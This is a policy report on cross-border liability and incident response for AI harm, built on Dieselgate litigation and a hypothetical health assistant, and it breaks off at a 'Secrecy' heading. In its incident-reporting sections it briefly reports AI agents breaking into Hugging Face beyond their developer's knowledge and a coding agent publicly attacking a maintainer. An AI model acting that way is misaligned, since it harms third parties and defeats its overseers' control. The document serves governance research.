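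Volkswagen began introducing the software in 2006. In May 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, published a study showing high emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the device to American regulators on 3 September 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced it on 18 September. The company still maintains that the software was unlawful only under American law.

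### What owners received

| Place | Who was covered | Compensation | Date | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers and lessees of more than 550,000 cars | More than $9.5 billion, including the price of returned cars | Settlements in 2016 and 2017 | Nationwide class action, joined with regulators' cases |
| Germany, model case | About 260,000 owners | €1,350 to €6,257 each, about €830 million in all | February 2020 | Test case by a consumer federation, then a settlement |
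| Germany, individual suits | Owners who sued separately | The purchase price, less a deduction for use | Leading judgment in May 2020 | Separate lawsuits |
| England and Wales | About 91,000 claimants | £193 million, or about £2,100 each on average | May 2022 | Group litigation that owners had to join, then a settlement |
| Italy | About 60,000 claimants | About €50 million, or some €830 each on average | By 2024 | Class action that owners had to join, then a settlement |
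| France | About 950,000 owners | Nothing yet through the class action | Hearing due in 2027 | Class action that owners have to join |

The American total is large partly because it includes the value of the cars themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that more than 86% of people who completed a claim gave their car back. German owners in the model case kept theirs, so it is fairer to compare the extra compensation. Claims Journal's *U.S. Consumers Received $9.8 Billion in Volkswagen Diesel Settlements* (2020) reports that most American owners were due $5,100 to $10,000 on top of the car's estimated value. At the exchange rate of the time, the low end of that range was about three and a half times the lowest German payment, and the high end was about one and a half times the highest.

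The smaller European sums come from DW's *VW pays millions in 'Dieselgate' settlement in Britain* (2022) and, for Italy, De Santis (2024). AFP's *French court convicts VW for 'consumer harm' in 'Dieselgate' scandal* (2026) reports that a French court ordered Volkswagen in May 2026 to pay €100,000 for harm to consumers in general. The French class action has not yet had a hearing on whether owners should get compensation.

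### Why American owners did better

An American class action normally covers everyone affected unless they opt out. Federal courts sent cases from across the country to one judge in California, who approved both the FTC's orders and the owners' class settlement. Volkswagen could therefore settle with nearly everyone at once, and owners did not have to prove their losses individually.

Germany had no comparable procedure when the scandal broke. From November 2018 a consumer association could bring a "model case", in which a court decides the legal questions that many people share, but each person would then have needed a separate lawsuit to get any money. More than 400,000 people joined the case against Volkswagen, according to BEUC's *Settlement reached* (2020). The federation that brought it, vzbv (2020), called the settlement "not generous" but the most it could achieve. The settlement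 paid an average of 15% of the purchase price and excluded anyone who bought a car after 2015 or lived outside Germany at the time of purchase.

English owners had to sign up to join the claim, and the losing side normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. In April 2020 the High Court ruled that the software was a defeat device, but owners still had to prove a loss. Volkswagen settled two years later without admitting liability or loss. It said it settled because of the cost of a six-month trial, according to Autovista24's *Volkswagen Group reaches 'Dieselgate' settlement with claimants in England and Wales* (2022).

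American regulators also had more leverage. The EPA could in theory seek a penalty of up to $37,500 for each car, and federal prosecutors were pursuing a criminal case. The American limit on nitrogen oxides was about a quarter of the European one, so the cars were hard to bring into compliance. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, accepted technical fixes and let the cars stay on the road.

That decision weakened German owners' claims. Motor Law (2020), a law blog, explains that an owner whose car stayed on the road after a software change seemed to have lost nothing. Volkswagen said that German consumers had no legal basis for compensation. But on 25 May 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, held that Volkswagen had exploited buyers' trust by deceiving the KBA, and that this was equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly. Volkswagen had to take the claimant's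 car back and refund the price, minus a sum for the kilometres driven.

The deduction made delay expensive for owners who kept driving. Suppose a car cost €30,000 and a court expects it to last 250,000 km. An owner who has driven 100,000 km loses €12,000 of the refund, and one who has driven the full distance gets nothing. Owners in the model case also had to accept or reject Volkswagen's offer by 20 April 2020, five weeks before the judgment. According to vzbv, Volkswagen insisted that they decide before the court's first hearing.

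The dispute has since spread to other engines and manufacturers, and courts now disagree about what the law means. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided that software which reduces exhaust cleaning outside a certain temperature range is a defeat device, even if it does not detect a test. In July 2026 an English judge read the same rule more narrowly, according to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). In a case covering about 1.6 million claimants, the judge required proof that the software was meant to work differently when it sensed a test, and rejected most of the main allegations. The courts disagreed even though Britain had kept the EU regulation's wording after leaving the Union, so copying another country's AI rules would not guarantee the same results either.

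### Where a buyer can sue

The German model case excluded buyers from abroad, so many of them needed another court. Under EU law, people can sue a company in the member state where it is based. If the claim concerns a wrong rather than a contract, they can also sue where the harmful act happened or where the damage occurred. Volkswagen was based in Germany, and the harmful act happened there too.

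An Austrian consumer association, representing 574 car buyers, sued Volkswagen in the Austrian city of Klagenfurt for about €3.6 million. Volkswagen objected that Austrian courts had no jurisdiction. EU law does not usually let people sue at home merely because they feel a financial loss there. But the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-343/19 Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Volkswagen AG* (2020) held that the loss occurred in Austria because the buyers paid more for their cars there than the cars were worth. It also found that a manufacturer that tampers with cars sold in other member states can reasonably expect lawsuits in those states.

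The ruling does not give buyers a general right to sue at home, as GAVC Law's *The CJEU's locus damni determination in Volkswagen* (2020) points out. An Austrian who bought the car in Munich would normally have to sue in Germany. The judges also did not adopt their adviser's proposal to require that the manufacturer intended to sell its cars in the country concerned.

In 2024, in a case against the Italian carmaker FCA, the CJEU gave jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the buyer receives the car, rather than the country where the buyer signs the contract. EAPIL's *The never ending diesel saga* (2024) objects that this lets a dealer and a customer decide where a manufacturer must defend itself, perhaps in a country where it never marketed the car. The objection would be stronger for software, which a customer can receive anywhere with an internet connection.

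These rules mostly protect people suing companies based in the EU. The family of a patient who died in Lyon could sue the health assistant's Irish subsidiary in France, because the injury happened there. If the family sued the American parent, a French court would generally apply France's own rules on jurisdiction. EU law makes an exception for consumers with a contract, who can sue a foreign company in their own country if it directs its business there. A user who accepted the assistant's terms of service might therefore have an easier route than a relative who never used it.

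### Harm from online publication

A web page can damage someone's reputation in every country at once, so the CJEU has developed special rules. Since 2011, a person has been able to claim compensation for all the harm either where the publisher is based or where the person has their "centre of interests", usually the country where they live. Courts elsewhere in the EU can award compensation only for the harm in their own country. In 2017 the CJEU added that only a court with jurisdiction over all the harm can order the publisher to remove or correct the material, because a web page cannot be corrected in one country alone.

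In 2021 the EU Court of Justice further narrowed claimants' option to sue at home by requiring that the material allow readers to identify the claimant as an individual, directly or indirectly. A Polish survivor of Auschwitz had sued over a German newspaper's phrase "Polish extermination camp", which did not identify him.

A woman whose photograph Grok altered to make her appear undressed would probably meet that condition and could ask a court in her home country to order X's Irish company to remove the image everywhere, but a group that a chatbot defamed in general terms probably could not. If the publisher is based outside the EU, national rules apply instead.

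### Which country's law applies

The court that hears a claim may have to apply foreign law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, this is normally the law of the country where the damage occurs. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law usually applies. For dangerous products, the first option is the law of the victim's country, if the product was marketed there. A company that could not reasonably have foreseen this marketing can rely on the law of its own country.

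A single court can therefore hear claims from several countries, but it cannot always treat them alike. Nearly 1,300 consumers from the Italian province of South Tyrol joined a collective action in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. The German judges had information about the company close at hand, but under the usual rule they would have to apply Italian law to cars bought in Italy. The case was still slow, and in May 2024 the court postponed the next hearing without setting a new date, according to *Il Consiglio di Stato conferma la sanzione dell'AGCM del 2016 a Volkswagen* (2024) by Centro Tutela Consumatori Utenti, the consumer centre that brought the case.

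### Foreign victims in American courts

Victims abroad often prefer American courts because juries can award large sums, lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, and claimants can demand a company's internal documents before trial. An American AI developer would also have most of its money in the United States. But a court can decline to hear a case even when it has jurisdiction over the company.

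Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, a judge can decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), relatives of Scottish passengers killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the aircraft's American makers. The US Supreme Court held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a resident's, and that less generous law abroad is not normally a reason to keep the case. Five years later, a federal judge in New York sent claims over the Bhopal gas leak to India. The leak had killed thousands of people, and Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant, paid $470 million in total compensation.

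A Californian decision is closer to the health assistant case. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of a Norwegian and a Swedish patient sued a Californian company whose heart valves had failed. The company had designed and made the valves in California, so much of the evidence was there. The state's Supreme Court still upheld an order suspending the cases in favour of Scandinavian courts, largely because those countries had the greater interest in protecting their patients.

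Judges usually require the company to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction in return, so families don't have to prove that the court has it. The doctrine also has a fair purpose, since without it Californian jurors would decide what care a patient in Oslo or Nairobi should expect. But families may lose access to the company's documents, and a poorer country's courts may struggle with a case about how engineers tested a model.

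### Taking a judgment abroad

Inside the EU, a civil judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others without a separate approval procedure. Outside the EU, the main attempt at a common system is the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019. Courts in countries that have joined it must enforce each other's civil judgments if the case had one of the links listed in the convention. It has applied between the EU and Ukraine since September 2023 and in the United Kingdom since July 2025.

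The links fit software badly. For death or physical injury, the act that directly caused the harm must have happened in the country whose court gave the judgment, wherever the injury occurred. If that act was releasing the update in the United States, a French judgment for the patient in Lyon would not qualify on this ground. The family could argue that the harmful act was the answer shown on a phone in Lyon, but no settled case law supports this. A fall in a car's value is not a physical injury. The convention also excludes defamation and privacy, and courts may refuse to enforce damages that punish a company beyond the actual loss.

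The United States signed the convention in 2022 but has not ratified it, so enforcement there depends mostly on state law. California generally enforces foreign awards of compensation if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and treated the defendant fairly. But a 2010 federal law bars enforcement of a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as the First Amendment does, or an American court would have reached the same result. The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to bribery could have won in Australia and still struggled to collect in the United States.

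Courts have good reason to check foreign judgments before enforcing them. In October 2025 Russia's Supreme Court upheld an order for Volkswagen to pay the carmaker GAZ about 16.9 billion roubles, in a commercial dispute unrelated to diesel emissions. Volkswagen is resisting enforcement. If a treaty required every country to enforce every judgment, even the least independent court could order the seizure of a company's assets in any member country.

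### Punishing one company twice

Victims in several countries can each claim their own losses, but a second fine may punish the same conduct again. In August 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen and its Italian subsidiary €5 million for selling the cars and advertising them as environmentally compliant. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined the parent company €1 billion for failing to supervise the development of the software and its installation in 10.7 million cars worldwide, including 700,000 sold in Italy. Only €5 million of the German fine was punishment, and the rest took away the company's gains.

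Volkswagen paid the German fine and waived its right to appeal, so that fine became final while the older Italian one was still before the courts. Volkswagen then relied on *ne bis in idem*, the rule in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against trying or punishing anyone twice for the same acts.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-27/22* (2023) explains how the rule applies. A consumer authority's fine counts as criminal if it is meant to punish and is severe enough, whatever national law calls it. The rule protects a company once one decision is final, even if another country issued its fine earlier. But the facts must be identical, and similar facts are not enough. Even then, a country may add a second penalty if three conditions are met:

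- The combined burden on the company is not excessive.
- Clear rules make it possible to predict which conduct could bring two penalties.
- The authorities coordinated their cases sufficiently and ran them close together in time.

The Italian court upheld the €5 million fine in March 2024. It found that the German prosecutors and the Italian authority had dealt with different facts, and that the rule against double punishment could not protect a company that was not a party to the German case. The Italian authority had fined Volkswagen and its Italian subsidiary jointly, so the second reason can cover only the subsidiary. The first reason is therefore more important, and it is persuasive as far as it goes, because failing to supervise engineers in Germany is different from misleading customers in Italy.

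The same argument is now under way in France, where a Paris court ordered Volkswagen in February 2026 to stand trial for deceiving customers and for environmental offences. The trial is unlikely to start before 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *Volkswagen to stand criminal trial in France over Dieselgate*). Volkswagen argues that the German fine already covered every car sold in France. It says the Braunschweig prosecutors agree, and that courts and authorities in Spain, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland and Portugal have accepted the argument.

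This rule favours the country that finishes first, even if people elsewhere suffered more. Volkswagen's billion-euro fine was not lenient, but another company facing several investigations could settle quickly with a lenient authority and use the result against the other authorities. The rule would matter in the Grok cases, because the Commission, Ireland's data protection regulator and the French courts may all want to punish X for the same events. If the facts of those cases overlap, X could complain that nobody coordinated the investigations.

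The EU's ban on punishing the same conduct twice does not cover American penalties. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and Germany fined the company a year later. A fine in California would also not protect an AI developer from being fined in Europe.

### New European rules for defective software

EU product liability law used to leave it unclear whether software was a product. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless.

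The directive's rules on evidence may help victims most. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A French prosecutor needs help from American officials to get an American developer's test results, but a French family suing under the directive might not, because the developer's refusal would strengthen the family's case.

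The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a fall in a car's value, so it would not have helped Volkswagen's customers. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they cause one of the listed harms. Someone whom Grok had undressed in an image would need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim.

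It is also unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer makes it a defective product. In 2021 the CJEU decided that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice. A reader had followed a column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. Under the new directive, too, information is not a product. The health assistant's developer could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The better view is probably that the software is the product and the wrong dose is evidence of its defect, but no court has decided this under the new law.

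Companies outside the EU are liable too, along with their importers or authorised representatives inside it. This gives victims a defendant within the EU, although a chatbot that an American company provides directly over the internet may have no importer. AI systems already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims that depend on fault, such as a lawsuit by a job applicant rejected by biased software. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties caused the AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Industry groups considered it unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw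 no agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on 27 national laws with different rules on proof.

### A shared fund for victims

A compensation fund could pay people without making each of them find a court, prove fault and collect a judgment. Tran examines several models. For COVID-19 vaccines, an international scheme compensated people in poorer countries for serious side effects without asking who was to blame, even where local courts barely functioned. For nuclear power, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee for damage beyond the insured amount. European countries later added a third layer, funded by several states. Nuclear treaties also send claims to one court, but an AI fund could work without that rule.

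Volkswagen's American settlement worked much like such a fund. Owners claimed under a fixed formula, and an independent supervisor checked how the company handled the claims. But a car's model and mileage roughly determine its value. A fund for the health assistant would have to compare a brief hospital stay in Dublin with a death in Nairobi, and decide whether the same injury deserves the same sum in countries with very different incomes. It would also need proof that the patient had followed the assistant's advice.

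Tran mainly worries about spending public money. Vaccines protect everyone, which justifies public support, but companies develop AI largely for profit. If taxpayers cover the losses, companies keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. A levy on developers would answer most of this objection. Oil companies already finance an international fund for tanker spills, and their contributions depend on how much oil they receive by sea. An AI levy could be based on revenue or computing power, though a flat rate would charge careful and careless developers alike.

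Deciding who should be liable is harder. A nuclear operator is usually large enough to bear liability alone, but a small firm that built its chatbot on someone else's model is not. Making the model's developer liable for every later use could discourage companies from releasing models openly. Governments would also have to define an "AI incident", and high minimum contributions would keep out the countries with the weakest courts and insurance.

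Rivalry between the United States and China makes a worldwide agreement unlikely. A smaller group of countries could start without them, as the oil fund did without the United States, and charge any developer that sells in its members' markets. But a company with no customers there could refuse to pay, which is the problem European regulators have with Clearview.

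## Arrangements between countries for AI incidents, agreed and proposed

A shared fund for victims would probably need a treaty. Telling one another when an AI system has caused harm would be much simpler, but governments have not yet agreed to do it, and no binding rule outside the EU specifically requires it. By December 2026 countries had produced a few voluntary texts, most of them after that summer's news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

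### What countries have agreed

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it provides for incidents | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Shared methods for testing models; no duty to report | None |
| OECD common reporting framework, February 2025 | Any country that wants to use it | 29 details to record about an incident, seven of them essential | None |
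| OECD incident monitor | Open to the public | A running collection of incidents from news reports | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | A request that governments share reports of serious incidents | None |
| US-China channel, 25 September 2026 | The United States and China | A line for communicating about AI incidents | Political announcement |
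| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | A promise to improve alerts and explore a mechanism for cooperation | None |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has done much of the groundwork for sharing information about AI incidents. Gomez, Ball and colleagues found in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) that laws and databases define an AI incident in many different ways. The OECD uses "incident" for an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and "hazard" for one that could plausibly do so. Its reporting framework gives every country the same form to fill in. If officials in Ireland and Kenya each record which AI system a patient had consulted, somebody can match the two cases. But the framework does not specify who sends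 the form, to whom or by when. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it cannot detect an incident before journalists report it.

The network of AI institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. Its founding members include the United States, Kenya, France and the EU, so of the countries in the health-assistant example, only Brazil was outside it. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members would be well placed to examine a faulty model together, but no agreement assigns them that task.

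The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the September call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the first signatories, including the leaders of Ireland and Kenya but not those of the United States, France or Brazil. It also asks United Nations members to explore an international institution that could convene states when AI models pass certain capability thresholds, though a model below those thresholds can still give lethal advice about blood thinners.

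Four days later the White House announced that the United States and China would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had previously discussed early warnings of potential threats, and that the next round of talks was due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. The channel would be most useful if one government were about to mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not help countries that are not on it.

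President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the longest list of signatories, with nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

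The preamble, which also appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting. The commitments are much weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That wording fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than the health assistant, which nobody hacked and which stayed under its developer's control. Its overdoses would have to count as one of the "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a poor fit because people have already died. Developers also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, but they do not promise to use those mechanisms when a foreign government asks.

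Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the United States had no central database of AI incidents at American companies, although several research groups wanted one. Federal agencies can demand information from companies case by case. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they checked the effects of companion chatbots on children. A 2006 law lets the commission share such material with foreign consumer agencies but does not require it to.

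### What governments and researchers propose

Singapore has made the most concrete proposal. At an online leaders' meeting on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued that no single country or company should keep the lessons of serious incidents to itself, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He suggested a voluntary pilot, described in EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then look for a secure way to exchange reports, and decide whether to build something larger only after a trial. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would submit reports, including reports of near misses. Most existing information comes from developers, who may never hear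 about failures in their customers' workplaces. Norway and Finland, which hosted the meeting, promised talks among experts but set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a wider agreement in 2027, called the "Manchester Compact". The statement from the Prime Minister's Office lists four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China both belong to it, but both would have to accept the wording.

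Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Working through the UN would include nearly every affected state, but a year is very little time for that many governments to negotiate. Governments did adopt the nuclear notification convention in five months, but they were responding to a recent disaster and the subject was narrow.

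Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, found that most existing efforts stop at transparency, sorting risks into classes or voluntary restraint. It proposes drafting crisis agreements in advance and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and cost, until governments have to approve the agreements. It also says existing bodies could write their own protocols without a treaty. The UN's technology office could cover cross-border incidents, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could cover market shocks caused by AI.

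A report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, sets out six pillars of shared infrastructure for incidents. Its central criticism, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, is that current mechanisms for sharing and responding to risks across borders are inadequate. The Future Society wants the infrastructure to be "internationally-distributed", with countries sharing the work instead of handing it to a single agency.

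The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* draws partly on a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. It suggests that countries keep national databases and that international bodies encourage shared ones. It also asks legislators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of carelessness, for some serious incidents. The experts did not all agree on these points.

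### Eight questions for deciding when to involve other countries

Any scheme needs a way to tell an international problem from a domestic one. Gomez and colleagues, most of them from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, propose one. They compared the EU and Californian reporting rules with those for health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance and cybersecurity, and arranged the result as a flowchart. Each case ends in escalation, which calls for an international response, in an alert, which passes on information or offers support, or in no action. The assessor works through eight questions:

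1. Did an AI system help to cause the event? The assessor also records how confident the answer is. If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while someone gathers more.
2. Is the system in scope? The full framework excludes no field, not even defence.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three. An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that make it work, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained. Or the developer cannot confirm that it can intervene in the system, correct it or shut it down. Any one of these means escalation at once.
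4. Is the event part of a pattern? Events that share a root cause within a set period count as one, and the assessor adds up the harm. The shared cause can be technical, such as the same model, a similar behaviour in different models, or a common kind of use or attacker.
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor checks that it falls into a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy, and rates it from 1 to 5. Level 4, "severe", and Level 5, "catastrophic", lead to escalation.
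6. Does the spread require other countries to help contain it, or to receive a warning? Harm can spread through a shared component, through copying of a dangerous capability, or through the way systems and people interact.
7. Has the event caused permanent harm with consequences in other countries, even if it has stopped spreading?
8. Did a near miss reveal a danger that other developers or countries may share? If so, they get an alert.

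The immediate triggers address cases where harm is hard to observe. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen cannot see what the thief does with them, so a response that depends on confirmed harm will usually come too late. The health regulations treat smallpox the same way.

Question 7 involves some arithmetic. The assessor asks whether anyone can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the model and its data, and whether society can recover. At each stage the variable *D* measures how much of the change is permanent, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. If the developer has lost control for good, *D* is 1 from that stage on. The total loss is then:

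*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is the number affected, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of adjusting to a new normal. Suppose 1,000 people each lose €2,000, half of the damage is permanent and the adjustment costs €200,000. The loss is €1.2 million, or €2.2 million if all the damage is permanent. The formula only illustrates the reasoning, because nobody knows these numbers on the first day. In practice the assessor starts with the highest value of *D* that the early reports allow and lowers it later. Downgrading a case too soon can permanently rule out some responses, whereas upgrading it too soon mostly wastes officials' time.

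### How the researchers tested the questions

The researchers worked through ten documented incidents, then changed the details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available, to see when the answer changed. Five cases led to escalation:

- a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool
- Grok's sexualised images
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- two Russian influence operations

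Two of the five cases produced alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three required no action. One of them was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in existing rules. Some apply only once harm is confirmed. Some judge each event alone, which misses damage that builds up over thousands of small cases. Others use legal phrases that nobody can test quickly, such as the EU's wording on fundamental rights. The Russian operations showed a further limit, because they left no trace in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence services, journalists and media auditors.

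This is a useful first test but an easy one, because the people who wrote the questions also answered them, with time to think and with the outcome already public. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with outsiders. The versions are also inconsistent about defence: the full framework excludes nothing, but the table of results discards a case about Israeli targeting systems as a test of the exclusion for military uses.

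The framework dates from April 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been a hard case for the third trigger. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents once it knew where they were, but for several days it did not know. The trigger should specify whether a developer counts as able to intervene when it does not know what its system is doing.

### The health assistant: the first four days

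To see how much of this would help today, suppose the imagined health assistant runs on one of the company's most advanced general-purpose models, the company has signed the EU's code of practice, and the assistant does not count as a medical device. If it did, other rules would also apply.

| Time after release | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The faulty update goes live in thirty countries | No rule requires notice to other governments |
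| Hour 30 | Hospitals in Lyon and Nairobi treat patients who are bleeding | No rule requires doctors to ask about a chatbot or report one |
| Hour 48 | Staff in California connect users' complaints to the update | EU reporting duty begins; ten days for a death under the code |
| Hour 50 | The company considers withdrawing the update | Regulators have some powers, but no rule has told them of the problem yet |
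| Hour 52 | The company restores the previous version | No AI rule requires it to keep the faulty one |
| Hour 60 | People who saw the advice are still following it | No AI rule requires the company to warn them |
| Hour 72 | Newspapers in France report the first deaths | No rule requires the United States to warn the other countries |
| Hour 96 | Kenya's health ministry reads the reports | Possibly the International Health Regulations |

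Only the company can act in the first two days, because no official knows that anything is wrong. Once regulators know, their powers apply only within their own jurisdictions. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only in the EU. Brazil and Kenya can have the service blocked at home. In the United States, a state attorney general can ask a court for an order, which could in practice change the assistant everywhere because the engineers are there. The company would probably withdraw the update before any of them could act, because leaving it in place would be ruinous.

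Restoring the old version does not help a patient who read the advice on Monday and takes a double dose on Wednesday. The company can message every user who asked about blood thinners, which is probably the most useful thing anyone can do at this point.

The company's engineers may also delete the faulty version. American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, so lawyers in California would probably tell the engineers to keep it. That protects people who sue in the United States but doesn't give a regulator in Nairobi the right to see the evidence.

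The International Health Regulations might work better than any of the AI texts. They define disease as an illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", which arguably covers a cluster of poisonings. Deaths caused by a chatbot's advice would be both serious and unusual, so a government would have to notify WHO, which could then ask other countries to look for cases. But a country with only one patient would have no reason to report, and WHO cannot question a software company.

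The eight questions run into the same difficulty. Ireland might have one patient and Brazil three, and each case would look like an ordinary mistake with pills. Only the pattern check would link them, and at hour 48 only the company has complaints from several countries. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers see most of the early signs but have the least reason to report them.

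While the update is live, the spread check points to escalation, because other countries need a warning. After the company withdraws it, the case depends more on whether several deaths rate as Level 4. If an assessor rated them Level 3 and decided that the remaining risk did not require other countries' help, the result could be an alert or nothing.

### The health assistant: the months after

| Time after release | What happens | Rule |
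|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | The company reports to the EU's AI Office | EU AI Act; no rule requires the office to tell Brazil or Kenya |
| Month 1 | Conversations that users deleted begin to disappear | France can ask the United States to preserve data; no such route for Kenya |
| Month 2 | Several countries open inquiries | The AI Office leads on the model inside the EU; no rule names a leader beyond it |
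| Month 6 | Foreign experts want to test the faulty version | No rule provides for a joint test |
| Month 12 | American records reach a French prosecutor, if they come at all | Mutual legal assistance |
| Year 2 onwards | Families seek compensation | National courts; no shared fund and no single court |

The gap in the second month would probably do the most lasting damage. Thirty governments would ask one company for much the same records, and the company could give each a slightly different answer. The American authorities are closest to the evidence, but they may not want to lead, and nothing obliges them to share what they find. The EU's single office would run the largest organised inquiry outside the United States, but a Kenyan official would have to hope that it published its conclusions.

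Compensation would depend on where the victim lived, so two patients who read the same sentence could receive very different sums, or one might receive nothing. A French family could sue the Irish subsidiary in France, but a Kenyan family might be unable to collect on a Nairobi judgment or persuade a Californian court to hear the case.

### Which proposal would fill which gap

| Gap | Closest proposal | What would still be missing |
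|---|---|---|
| Doctors and users have nowhere to report | Singapore's pilot | Hospitals that think to ask about a chatbot |
| Nobody adds up cases from different countries | The OECD's form, the pattern check and a shared database | A body to run the database and act on it |
| No duty to warn other governments | Shared reporting in the September call; the mechanism that the Paris signatories may explore | A binding duty on the home state |
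| No authority can order a worldwide fix | The Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms | Anyone with the power to order their use |
| No duty to keep the model and logs | GovAI's recommendation on preserving data | Access for foreign investigators |
| No lead investigator | None of the governments' texts | An agreed rule, perhaps on aviation's model |
| No one responsible for payment | Strict liability; a levy on developers | Contributions from companies outside the scheme |

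Singapore's pilot could start soonest and would help earliest in the timeline, at hour 30. It does not need the developer's cooperation or the home state's consent, because the reports come from the places where the harm occurs. If hospitals in Singapore and France each reported a bleeding patient, somebody would notice that both patients had used the same assistant. Closing the table's other early gap, the lack of a warning between governments, requires the United States, which signed neither the September call nor the Paris one. Of the present proposals, the Manchester Compact is the most likely to include the United States.

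Governments have paid much less attention to the later gaps. They have written at length about sharing information but not about who should direct an investigation. The Paris signatories do accept that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders. A shared database would still help a lead investigator, once countries had agreed who that should be.

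### Secrecy

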